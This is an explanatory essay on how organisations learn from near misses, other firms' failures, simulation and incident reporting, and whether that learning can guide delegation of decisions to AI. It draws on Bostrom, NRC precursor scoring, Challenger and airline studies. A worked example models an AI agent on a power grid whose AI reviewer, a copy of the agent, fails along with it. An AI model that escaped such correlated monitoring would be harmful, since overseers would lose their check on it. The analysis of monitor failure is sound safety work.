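# Learning before disaster: near misses, other people's failures, simulation and incident reporting, and whether they can guide delegation to AI

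## Why learning from one's own disasters can fail, and the reply

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research, describes how firms, agencies and other organisations learn by drawing lessons from history and building them into "routines", which include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. A lesson stored in a routine can outlast the people who learned it. For example, a new employee can follow a checklist without ever hearing about the accident that prompted it.

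Learning from one's own disasters can fail when nobody recovers from the accident. This problem is familiar from nuclear weapons, and it now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), as firms and governments hand AI systems work that people used to do. Those who think the problem is manageable point to fields that learned without waiting for the worst to happen. Aviation crews report their own mistakes in confidence, nuclear power operators inspect one another's plants, and states have had to learn about nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war. The question is how well such learning has worked and whether it could guide delegation to AI.

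*Delegation to AI* means letting an AI system take over decisions or actions from people, with little or no human approval of each one. For example, a household delegates in this sense if it lets an AI assistant pay bills straight from the bank account, but not if the assistant only drafts payments that someone then checks and sends.

### The argument from survivable failures

One reason for calm about delegation is that competition might correct it. The argument, with the objection to it, runs as follows:

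1. Competition rewards firms that delegate more. A firm that drops human approval works faster and more cheaply than a rival that keeps it, so the rival follows.
2. Some firms delegate too much. Their systems fail, and the firms lose money, customers or lawsuits.
3. The firms that failed either go out of business or reform, and the others take note. After enough rounds the industry arrives at a tolerable level of delegation, although nobody knew that level in advance.
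4. All this works only if failures are survivable and repeated.
5. An irreversible catastrophe, meaning a disaster after which the society that suffered it cannot recover or correct its course, is neither. So the process cannot teach a society to avoid one.

Levitt and March distinguish learning from selection, in which organisations keep their form and the unfit ones die off. Selection can work even when a failure destroys a firm, provided that competitors remain to take over its customers, but a firm can reform only if it survives. A catastrophe that ruins the whole society removes the competitors along with the firm, so neither process can work.

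Repetition matters because a short record of rare events carries little information. Suppose a careless way of delegating has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful way has a 0.1% chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is $0.99^{10}$, about 90%, for the careless method and $0.999^{10}$, about 99%, for the careful one. A manager who sees ten clean years, without knowing which method produced them, should shift the odds towards the careful one by a factor of only about 1.1, even though the careless method is ten times as dangerous.

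The manager may well feel better informed than that. According to Levitt and March, an organisation becomes more likely to use a routine once that routine has met its target, and it distinguishes success from failure more sharply than it distinguishes degrees of either. A narrow escape therefore tends to count as a success. They call one result "superstitious learning". In good times only an exceptionally bad routine produces a failure, so the organisation credits whatever it happened to be doing. A manager who learned this way would treat each quiet month with an unsupervised system as a reason to remove another check, until a failure occurred.

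### Bostrom's limit on trial and error

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard statement of the limit on learning from one's own disasters. It classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while the genocide of a people is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

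Bostrom writes of existential risks that "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argues that people formed their attitudes to danger through experience of wild animals, epidemics, Bhopal, Chernobyl and two world wars, all of which humankind as a whole survived. The resulting habit of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for a disaster that leaves no one to learn. He wants people to use foresight instead, and to accept the moral and economic costs of prevention before they have experienced the danger. He also observes that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets may undersupply, and this observation is a problem for anyone who expects competition to correct errors.

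Critics have objected to his threshold for calling a disaster "existential". *Endgame Philosophy* argues that it is needlessly high, because it puts planetary disasters with survivors in a lesser category. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. If so, there will usually be survivors who can learn from the disaster, though only after an appalling loss of life.

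The definition of irreversible catastrophe above is deliberately wider than Bostrom's and includes a single country permanently losing the ability to govern itself. That country would learn nothing useful from the disaster, but others could study it and change course, which they could not do after a global catastrophe. So the conclusion that trial and error fails applies most strictly to disasters that reach everyone at once.

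### Learning from thin experience

The reply begins with *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), a paper about how organisations in general turn infrequent events into interpretations of history. With a sample of "fewer than one", an organisation must learn about something that has not yet happened to it. March and colleagues review two strategies, experiencing an event more richly and simulating experience.

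Richer experience means studying a single event closely. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends this for aviation, treating a unique incident or accident as a detailed story rather than as one data point. People with different expertise will interpret the same story differently, and an organisation can learn by combining their interpretations. The reason for this approach is that an industry that learns mainly from accidents has less to learn from as accidents become rarer.

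*Experiencing the Improbable* contrasts two ways of viewing rare events, either as probabilities to estimate from frequencies or as unique events to make sense of. On the first view, a single crash is a sample of one. On the second, it contains dozens of smaller events, such as a part that wore out early, a skipped inspection or a display that the crew misread. These also happen on days without a crash, so investigators can look for them elsewhere. One disaster may therefore be weak evidence of how often disasters happen but good evidence of how they come about.

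The same reasoning applies to events that ended well. A *near miss* is an event that did no serious harm but could have if one or a few things had gone differently. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and finds the crossing empty. Evidence from aviation can be much more precise. PSC's *World2Rules Uses Robotics Institute's Amelia-42 Dataset to Learn Rules* recounts that on March 12, 2026, a controller at New York's JFK airport told an Air Canada jet that had just landed to wait before crossing a runway, because an EVA Air jet was coming in. The crew acknowledged the instruction. But they kept moving until the controller called "stop" four times, according to Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior*. A *barrier* is a safeguard that must fail before a fault becomes an accident. The instruction to wait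 was a barrier that failed, but the controller's alertness, another barrier, worked.

Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) shows how much a count of accidents can leave out. In one month of surveillance data from four airports, researchers found no taxiway collisions between aircraft. But at JFK alone, they found eight situations in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, out of 148,883 interactions, or roughly one in 18,600. Investigators can start with the known places and times of those eight events, but they would have little to work with if they counted only collisions.

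People can take a near miss as proof that the system works or as evidence that it is vulnerable, as Claims Journal notes. In hospitals, near misses occur more often than events that harm patients, but staff find them harder to grasp and learn from, according to *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*.

A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms the first part of a known path to an accident. For example, a dead battery in a smoke alarm does no harm by itself, but it can become deadly if a fire breaks out at night. Because that path is known, a landlord can count dead batteries without waiting for fires. An incident can be both a precursor and a near miss, but a precursor need not have come close to causing harm. An event can be identified as a precursor only if somebody already knows the path, which limits the concept's use where the technology is new.

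Simulating experience includes imagining histories that did not happen. At JFK, one might ask what would have happened if the controller had been busy with another aircraft for a few seconds. According to Levitt and March, such hypothetical histories not only provide more cases but are also less politically charged than real disasters, after which disputes over responsibility and liability confuse the inferences people draw. However, an imagined history may be wrong about what would have happened.

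Finally, people can learn vicariously, by changing their own practice because of what happened to someone else. After a burglar climbs through a neighbour's unlocked kitchen window, for example, the whole street starts locking its windows. *Vicarious learning* gives people more experience to learn from, but less than it seems when the experiences are not independent. If ten firms run the same AI model in the same way, their combined experience is closer to one long trial than to ten separate ones.

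The reply is that an irreversible catastrophe may have parts that occur separately in ordinary life, and if it does, a society can learn about the whole without suffering it. The argument depends mostly on whether the catastrophe can be divided this way. March and colleagues cautioned that their methods are not guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival.

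### Small trials against foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the defence of trial and error further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued against requiring that new things be proven safe before anyone tries them, because this rule forbids the trials that would reveal which things are dangerous and forgoes the safety that new things often bring. He contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict. For other dangers, he preferred many small trials, whose errors do little harm and whose lessons accumulate before a large error occurs.

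This partly contradicts Bostrom. Wildavsky thought that planners are poor at foreseeing novel dangers and that each precaution against an imaginary danger uses up resources needed for real ones. But he was defending small errors, while Bostrom was writing about terminal ones. The remaining disagreement is over whether small errors have the same causes as terminal ones. An AI assistant that pays the wrong bill may reveal the fault that would later make a more powerful system dangerous. Or the dangerous fault may appear only once systems are more capable, or once people depend on them too heavily to switch them off, in which case people would learn little about it from a thousand wrong payments. It also matters whether a trial stays small, which in software depends on what the system can reach.

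The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, though they leave a role for regulation. They therefore favour resilience over drastic measures designed around a hypothetical superintelligence. Their argument depends on the forecast of slow adoption. If firms hand important decisions to AI within a couple of years, they may not understand the errors of one round before the next begins. A business also has little reason to penalise mistakes that it cannot see or does not have to pay for.

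### Five steps that any such learning needs

The same five things have to happen before a lesson makes anyone safer, whether it comes from a near miss, someone else's failure or a simulation.

1. **Someone notices the event.** The driver who ran the red light while looking at a phone may never find out. Delegation makes this step harder, because the person who used to approve each action was also the person best placed to see that something was off.

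2. **Someone records it.** Much experience goes unrecorded, Levitt and March point out, simply because recording it costs too much. Organisations also declare some exceptions not to be precedents, which keeps the rules stable and loses the information.

3. **Someone interprets it.** *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* lists wishful thinking and reliance on prior beliefs among the reactions that rare events provoke. Supporters of a policy have a further escape, in Levitt and March's account: they can read its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

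4. **Someone passes the lesson on.** A regulator can broadcast it as a rule, or staff can carry it with them when they change jobs. Competition gets in the way where the lesson is also a technical secret, since the firm that shares it gives up an advantage. A lesson can get lost inside a single firm too, when experienced staff leave faster than they can teach their successors.

5. **Someone acts on it.** Organisations have failed at this step with the warnings already in hand. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case in which people did not deal effectively with the signals from precursor incidents. Even a lesson that an organisation has adopted can fade, because people most easily recall the routines that they use often and have used recently. A routine for preventing a very rare disaster may be neither.

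## What near misses reveal about the risk of catastrophe

A near miss helps prevent a catastrophe only if it carries information about one. How much information it carries depends on how the safety barriers fail, especially whether they fail together.

### What a learner can count

Suppose a power company lets an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, switch lines on a national grid. It makes 10,000 risky switches a year. Three barriers stand between a bad switch and a collapse from which the country never recovers: the agent checks its own order, a simulator tries the order out, and a second AI model reviews it. Any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse. Each fails once in 100 times, and the failures are independent. The expected numbers per year are:

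- exactly one barrier fails: $10{,}000 \times 3 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^2 \approx 294$
- exactly two fail: $10{,}000 \times 3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 \approx 3$
- all three fail: $10{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 0.01$

The company can therefore study hundreds of small failures a year while expecting one catastrophe a century.

Now suppose the reviewer is a copy of the model that runs the agent, so strange orders that fool the agent tend to fool the reviewer too. The reviewer still fails once in 100 times overall, but it fails half the time when the first two barriers have failed. Those two fail together about once a year ($10{,}000 \times 0.01^2$), so the expected rate is about 0.5 catastrophes a year.

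| Expected events per year | Independent barriers | Third barrier fails half the time after the first two |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier fails | 294 | 294 |
| Two barriers fail | 2.97 | 2.48 |
| All three fail | 0.01 | 0.5 |

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several barriers fail for one shared reason. The risk of catastrophe has risen fiftyfold, but the number of single failures is the same, and the number of double failures has fallen slightly because some have become catastrophes. A manager who tracked the total number of near misses would think that safety had improved slightly.

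The manager can learn otherwise only when the first two barriers fail together, which happens about once a year and tests whether the third one holds. If the third barrier is the bad one, half of these tests end in catastrophe. A good barrier holds with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.5, so a test that ends well should about double the manager's odds that the barrier is good, and five in a row should raise them about thirtyfold. But a company with the bad barrier has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five tests without a catastrophe.

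Testing the reviewer offline would be much safer. If the company gave it 20 orders that had already got past the first two barriers, a bad reviewer would pass about ten of them and a good one would probably pass none. But someone would first have to suspect the third barrier, and nothing in the 294 single failures would give them a reason to.

### What a clean record rules out

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that have not happened yet, the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. To derive it, look for the probability $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

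$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above roughly 10%, so the true rate could still be higher than many patients would accept.

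On the power grid, a year without a catastrophe is 10,000 clean trials. The upper bound on the risk is then 3 in 10,000 per switch, or three catastrophes a year, so the record is consistent with both columns of the table. The company would need six clean years to lower the bound to 0.5 catastrophes a year, and 300 to lower it to 0.01. Even these figures assume that the risk stays the same. If the company replaces the AI model every few months, some of the old trials no longer count.

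The rule uses only the number of trials. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback consider this a mistake when people know more than that, and they recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from the available knowledge. They also warn that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when people rely on it later. For example, a new procedure with 100 trials and no failures has an upper bound of 3%, while an old one with 10,000 trials and no failures has a bound of 0.03%. A manager who treated these bounds as estimates would spend the safety budget on the new procedure, even if engineers had good reason to think the old one more dangerous.

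### How the US nuclear regulator scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses that further knowledge in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors this way. The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

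The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discards about 85% of them.
2. An analyst looks at the rest. Some drop out quickly, for example because a damaged part could still do its job.
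3. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the known sequences of failures that lead to core damage. The analyst marks as failed whatever did fail and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. If the crew had a realistic way to recover, the analyst counts that as well.
4. The model then gives a probability of core damage. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment.

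The probability takes one of two forms. If an event upset the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of service. At the Susquehanna plant in 2024, for instance, a faulty part left a backup diesel generator unable to perform its function for 96 days.

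An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and as a "significant" one at one in 1,000. For events that upset the reactor, the NRC sets a higher threshold for precursors at plants where a plain loss of cooling water supply or of the main heat sink would itself score above one in a million. The transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor under the plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

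On the power grid, a failure of the first barrier alone would score $0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in 10,000, if the analyst assumed the other two were independent. With the bad reviewer, the true figure is $0.01 \times 0.5$, or one in 200. The score's accuracy depends on how well the analyst knows what the barriers have in common.

Near misses at nuclear plants show that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps, including the steam-driven pump meant to work without electricity. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at 3%. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both of the breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically stuck because the same part had jammed in each. Operators shut it down by hand, and had to do so again when the breakers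 stuck a second time within days. The highest estimate on the NRC's list, 40%, is for Browns Ferry in Alabama, where an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables in 1975. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling because the cables for its separate systems were too close together.

Events like these allow the NRC to correct its models, which is one of the programme's stated purposes. But analysts can use the models to score only the hazards they include. Earthquakes were missing from some plants' models until December 2017, and most models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

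A near miss that precedes an accident can also have an unremarkable score. In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC retrospectively scored the event at one in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant. Some other events on the list scored dozens of times higher. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. One accident doesn't refute a score of one in 1,000, but the case shows why the NRC follows up events that very probably would have ended well.

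By this measure American plants have become much safer. The NRC's list of significant precursors begins in 1969, and only four of them happened after 1986, the last at Davis-Besse in 2002. Counts from different years are not fully comparable, because the agency has changed its criteria and models. It thinks it undercounted precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, though it may also have overestimated the danger of some of them.

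The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the agency analysed 24 potential precursors out of 165 reports in 2024 and identified ten precursors, including one without an operator's report. Eight of the ten were based on inspectors' findings, as were about half of those in the past decade. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported that the NRC was proposing to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. Operators report most of the underlying failures anyway, so the cut would not hide half of the precursors. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found things the plants had not. An event that nobody finds is not scored, so a fall in precursors after such a cut would be hard to interpret.

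### Why ratios of minor to major accidents mislead

Many safety programmes have relied on a simpler method, which is to prevent large accidents by reducing small ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that behind every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Companies took this to mean that large accidents would decline in proportion to small ones.

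A manager could estimate the risk of large accidents from the number of small ones if the ratio between them were fixed. In the table above, the company sees 294 single failures a year whether or not its barriers are independent, but there are 29,400 single failures for every catastrophe when the barriers are independent and 588 when they are not. A manager who applied the ratio from one case to this year's count in the other would get the risk wrong by a factor of 50.

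Small and large accidents may also have different causes. People slip far more often than refineries explode, and a rule about using handrails reduces slips but not explosions. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

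The nuclear figures are a good check on this because the NRC estimates the risk of each event as well as counting it. It identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Preventing either one would have reduced the risk more than preventing a dozen ordinary precursors. The low total also hid a problem with backup diesel generators, which accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, as many as in the worst three years on record.

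Reporting adds another difficulty. If a company rewards departments for having few incidents, staff can meet the target by reporting fewer of them.

### How people read a near miss

People may misread even a near miss that carries a clear warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations learn less from near misses than from failures because they count near misses as successes. In their first experiment, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a success that depended on luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

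In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course for a vehicle on Mars. The screens that Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper show that everyone saw the same data on how often the equipment failed. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier course more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had read about the near misses felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This does not fit well with the innocent explanation that people who hear a vehicle has survived several storms learn something about how sturdy it is, and so reasonably take a little more risk. Similarly, a driver who has got home drunk three times might still estimate the odds of a crash correctly but stop worrying about them.

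The effect of a near miss depends on what people notice about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost occurred. A householder whose street escapes a flood may skip the insurance next year, but probably not if the water stopped at the doorstep. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's 2016 study of airlines found a similar difference outside the laboratory. People seem much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for safety professionals, calls the research on this "unequivocal".

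These are mostly choices in invented scenarios, which had no real consequences for the people making them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger suggests that experts with real responsibilities can make similar choices.

### The Challenger launch decision

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. The shuttle came home safely, and the engineers worked out that the ring could tolerate that much erosion. Gas damaged rings on later flights too, and on one in 1985 it burned through a primary ring and reached the backup.

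The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the familiar explanation that they had broken them and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Each time a shuttle returned safely but with damaged rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found that it was only slightly outside what they had accepted before, and accepted it as well, so the range of damage they regarded as normal grew. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

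Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three when gas eroded a ring a third of the way through. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong with the design, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict how far it would go the next time.

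On the evening before the launch of January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The evidence looked weak because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers had data on the near misses that evening but no comparison with the uneventful flights.

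The cold stiffened both the primary and backup rings, so the backup was weakest just when the primary was likely to fail. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### Disasters that leave no observers

After Challenger, investigators recovered the wreckage and the shuttle programme changed its design. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is about disasters that would leave nobody to investigate them. People who estimate the frequency of such disasters from their own history will underestimate it, because they can only look back on a history that allowed them to exist.

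The paper's simplest model has two numbers. A catastrophe has probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability $Q$ of surviving it if it does. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that survivors will find the catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, then out of 1,000 planets, the catastrophe strikes 500 and leaves survivors on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 have the catastrophe in their past, which is about 9%. The true probability is 50%, so the survivors' estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. As $Q$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give no confidence at all about a disaster that would certainly kill everyone.

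They use this to criticise an argument about particle colliders. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that colliders could not destroy the Earth, because higher-energy cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years. But nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they estimated the rate of the most drastic kind of disaster at less than one in a billion per year.

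The extent of the bias is debatable, because the model takes the survivors' existence as given. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would be dead if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Survival might similarly be some evidence that the risk was low. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have a long geological record. Human-made dangers have hardly any record to be biased, although the same doubt arises about decades of nuclear close calls that all ended well.

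Near misses avoid part of the problem because people survive to report them. A country with the bad reviewer on its power grid has about an 8% chance of lasting five years. If it does last, its engineers will find that the third barrier held every time the first two failed together, perhaps two or three times. Engineers in a country with the good reviewer will very probably find the same, but with about five cases. Such small counts vary so much by chance that neither group could safely tell which reviewer its country had.

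## Whether organisations learn from the failures of others

A power company whose first two barriers fail together once a year gets only one test of its third barrier each year, so it learns slowly from its own record. If ten such companies in ten countries shared their records, they would have about ten tests a year to learn from.

Organisations don't always use such evidence when they have it. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Haunschild and Sullivan recount in *Learning from Complexity* (2002) that British Airways, the only other airline that flew Concorde, had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them. It is hard to think of a case in which one operator's experience was more relevant to another.

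### Evidence from airlines, banks and railways

The most direct evidence that organisations learn from others' failures comes from Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's 2016 study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own or at another airline. They improved after near misses only when the danger had been obvious, which fits the finding that people tend to read near misses as successes. The study's main weakness is that the Federal Aviation Administration may respond to one airline's accident by ordering the same repair at all of them. The others would then improve even if their own staff had learned nothing.

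Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied how the survival of American commercial banks was related to failures and near-failures among other banks and thrifts (savings institutions). Local cases improved a bank's chances of survival more than distant ones did. This makes sense if banks in the same town lend to the same farms and property developers, because one bank's bad loans are then a warning about the others' loans. But a local failure also removes a competitor. The surviving banks can take over its customers and last longer without learning anything, so any estimate of learning has to separate these two effects.

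How much an organisation learns from other organisations' failures may depend on how its own record compares with its target. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, examined the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway learned mainly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to its target. As the rate moved away from the target, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. However, Congress deregulated much of the industry in 1980 and many railways then merged or abandoned track, so accident costs would probably have changed a good deal even without any learning.

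### Studies that mostly measure learning from one's own failures

Three other studies are relevant, but their main results concern what organisations learned from their own failures.

Haunschild and Sullivan analysed 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Their index is

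$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. It is zero if every cause falls into one category and about 1.39 if the causes are spread evenly over four. They calculated it both within single events and across all of an airline's events, giving recent years more weight. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety across events predicted about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1.

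An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on another plane's engines. After either accident alone, the airline could have blamed the people involved. When managers looked for a connection, they found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had rushed both the pilot and the crew.

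The study's evidence on other airlines' experience is weaker. It measured "industry experience" as the total miles all airlines had flown, and a higher total predicted fewer accidents only at airlines with mixed fleets, which were mostly major carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that this total also captures better technology and changes in regulation, since it rises every year along with them.

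*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) concluded from orbital rocket launches that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, 426 of which failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they had kept an estimated 89% of what they learned from failures but only 34% of what they learned from successes. These percentages describe how quickly a statistical effect faded and do not come from tests of what engineers remembered.

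In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) asked whether US coal mines learn from other mines' disasters as well as their own. BYU, his university, reports that a fatal accident in a coal mine reduces the likelihood of another by about 85%, and that the effect is gone after five years. The figure probably describes the mine that had the accident, because fatal accidents happen in American coal mines every year and the national rate could not fall by 85% after each one. BYU nevertheless presents it as a sign that the collapse at the Crandall Canyon mine, which killed nine people in 2007, made American mining safer. In April 2010, less than three years later, an explosion at another company's mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners.

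### What makes someone else's failure count

Suppose a nurse at one hospital sets an infusion pump to give ten times the intended dose of a drug, and the patient dies. Staff at a second hospital who see the newspaper headline can't tell whether the same thing could happen there, and they may assume that the nurse was careless. If an investigator then reports publicly that the pump's keypad makes it easy to miss a decimal point, every hospital that owns the pump has something specific to check.

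A public account of causes lets outsiders judge how similar they are to the organisation that failed. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?*, a chapter on freight railways, describes four ways of learning from accidents, two of which rely on an outside agency. A railway can analyse its own accidents or imitate how other railways responded to theirs. It can also adopt an agency's recommendations after a particular accident, or comply with a regulator's rules, which are based on accidents across the whole system and apply even to railways that would never have read the reports.

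Outsiders must also be able to see that something went wrong. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes rocket launches as "high profile and hard to conceal". A software company can often fix a serious fault before outsiders notice, and may prefer to keep an embarrassing one quiet.

Severe failures attract more attention than near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost insulating foam during launch but returned safely, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later Columbia also lost foam during launch, and all seven people on board died. strategy+business reports that investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. If NASA could overlook its own near miss because the flight had ended well, other organisations are even less likely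 to study that near miss.

Blame makes learning harder both inside and outside the organisation that failed. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that once an airline has fired or replaced a pilot, people tend to assume that the problem has gone too. A competitor can dismiss the accident even more easily, because it never employed that pilot. Blame also discourages people from reporting failures. The management scholar Amy Edmondson, quoted by Bennett and Snyder in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), has asked executives what share of failures in their organisations are truly blameworthy, and they usually answer 2% to 5%. When she asks what share their organisations treat as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%.

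Someone also has to read the reports. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with mixed fleets may learn more from the industry because they are more likely to have departments that analyse its data. A small airline can download the same accident reports, but they won't help unless someone's job includes reading them and checking the airline's own planes. This check takes much less work when people know what to look for, and in 2026 a rival's incident prompted AI laboratories to search their own records.

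### How chance and regulation can look like learning

Edmondson thinks organisations that learn from failure are exceptional, while most of the statistical studies find that such learning is common. Bennett and Snyder argue that a flaw in a standard statistical method may explain part of the disagreement. The method estimates an equation like this one, in which $S$ is the number of an organisation's past successes and $F$ the number of its past failures:

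$$\text{chance of failure} = \alpha + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 F.$$

If $\beta_2$ is negative, each past failure appears to make the next one less likely, and researchers interpret this as learning.

Bennett and Snyder tried the method on random data. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before, so there was nothing to learn. In the example they show, each past failure still appeared to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the true chance of failure, and the result was statistically significant.

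We can see why by dividing the record into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. Because the failure always comes last, the method makes successes appear to lead to failure. But the true chance of failure is constant, so the estimated effect of past failures comes out negative, which offsets this apparent rise over time. Bennett and Snyder also show that the usual tests of significance are unreliable when a variable accumulates over an organisation's whole history.

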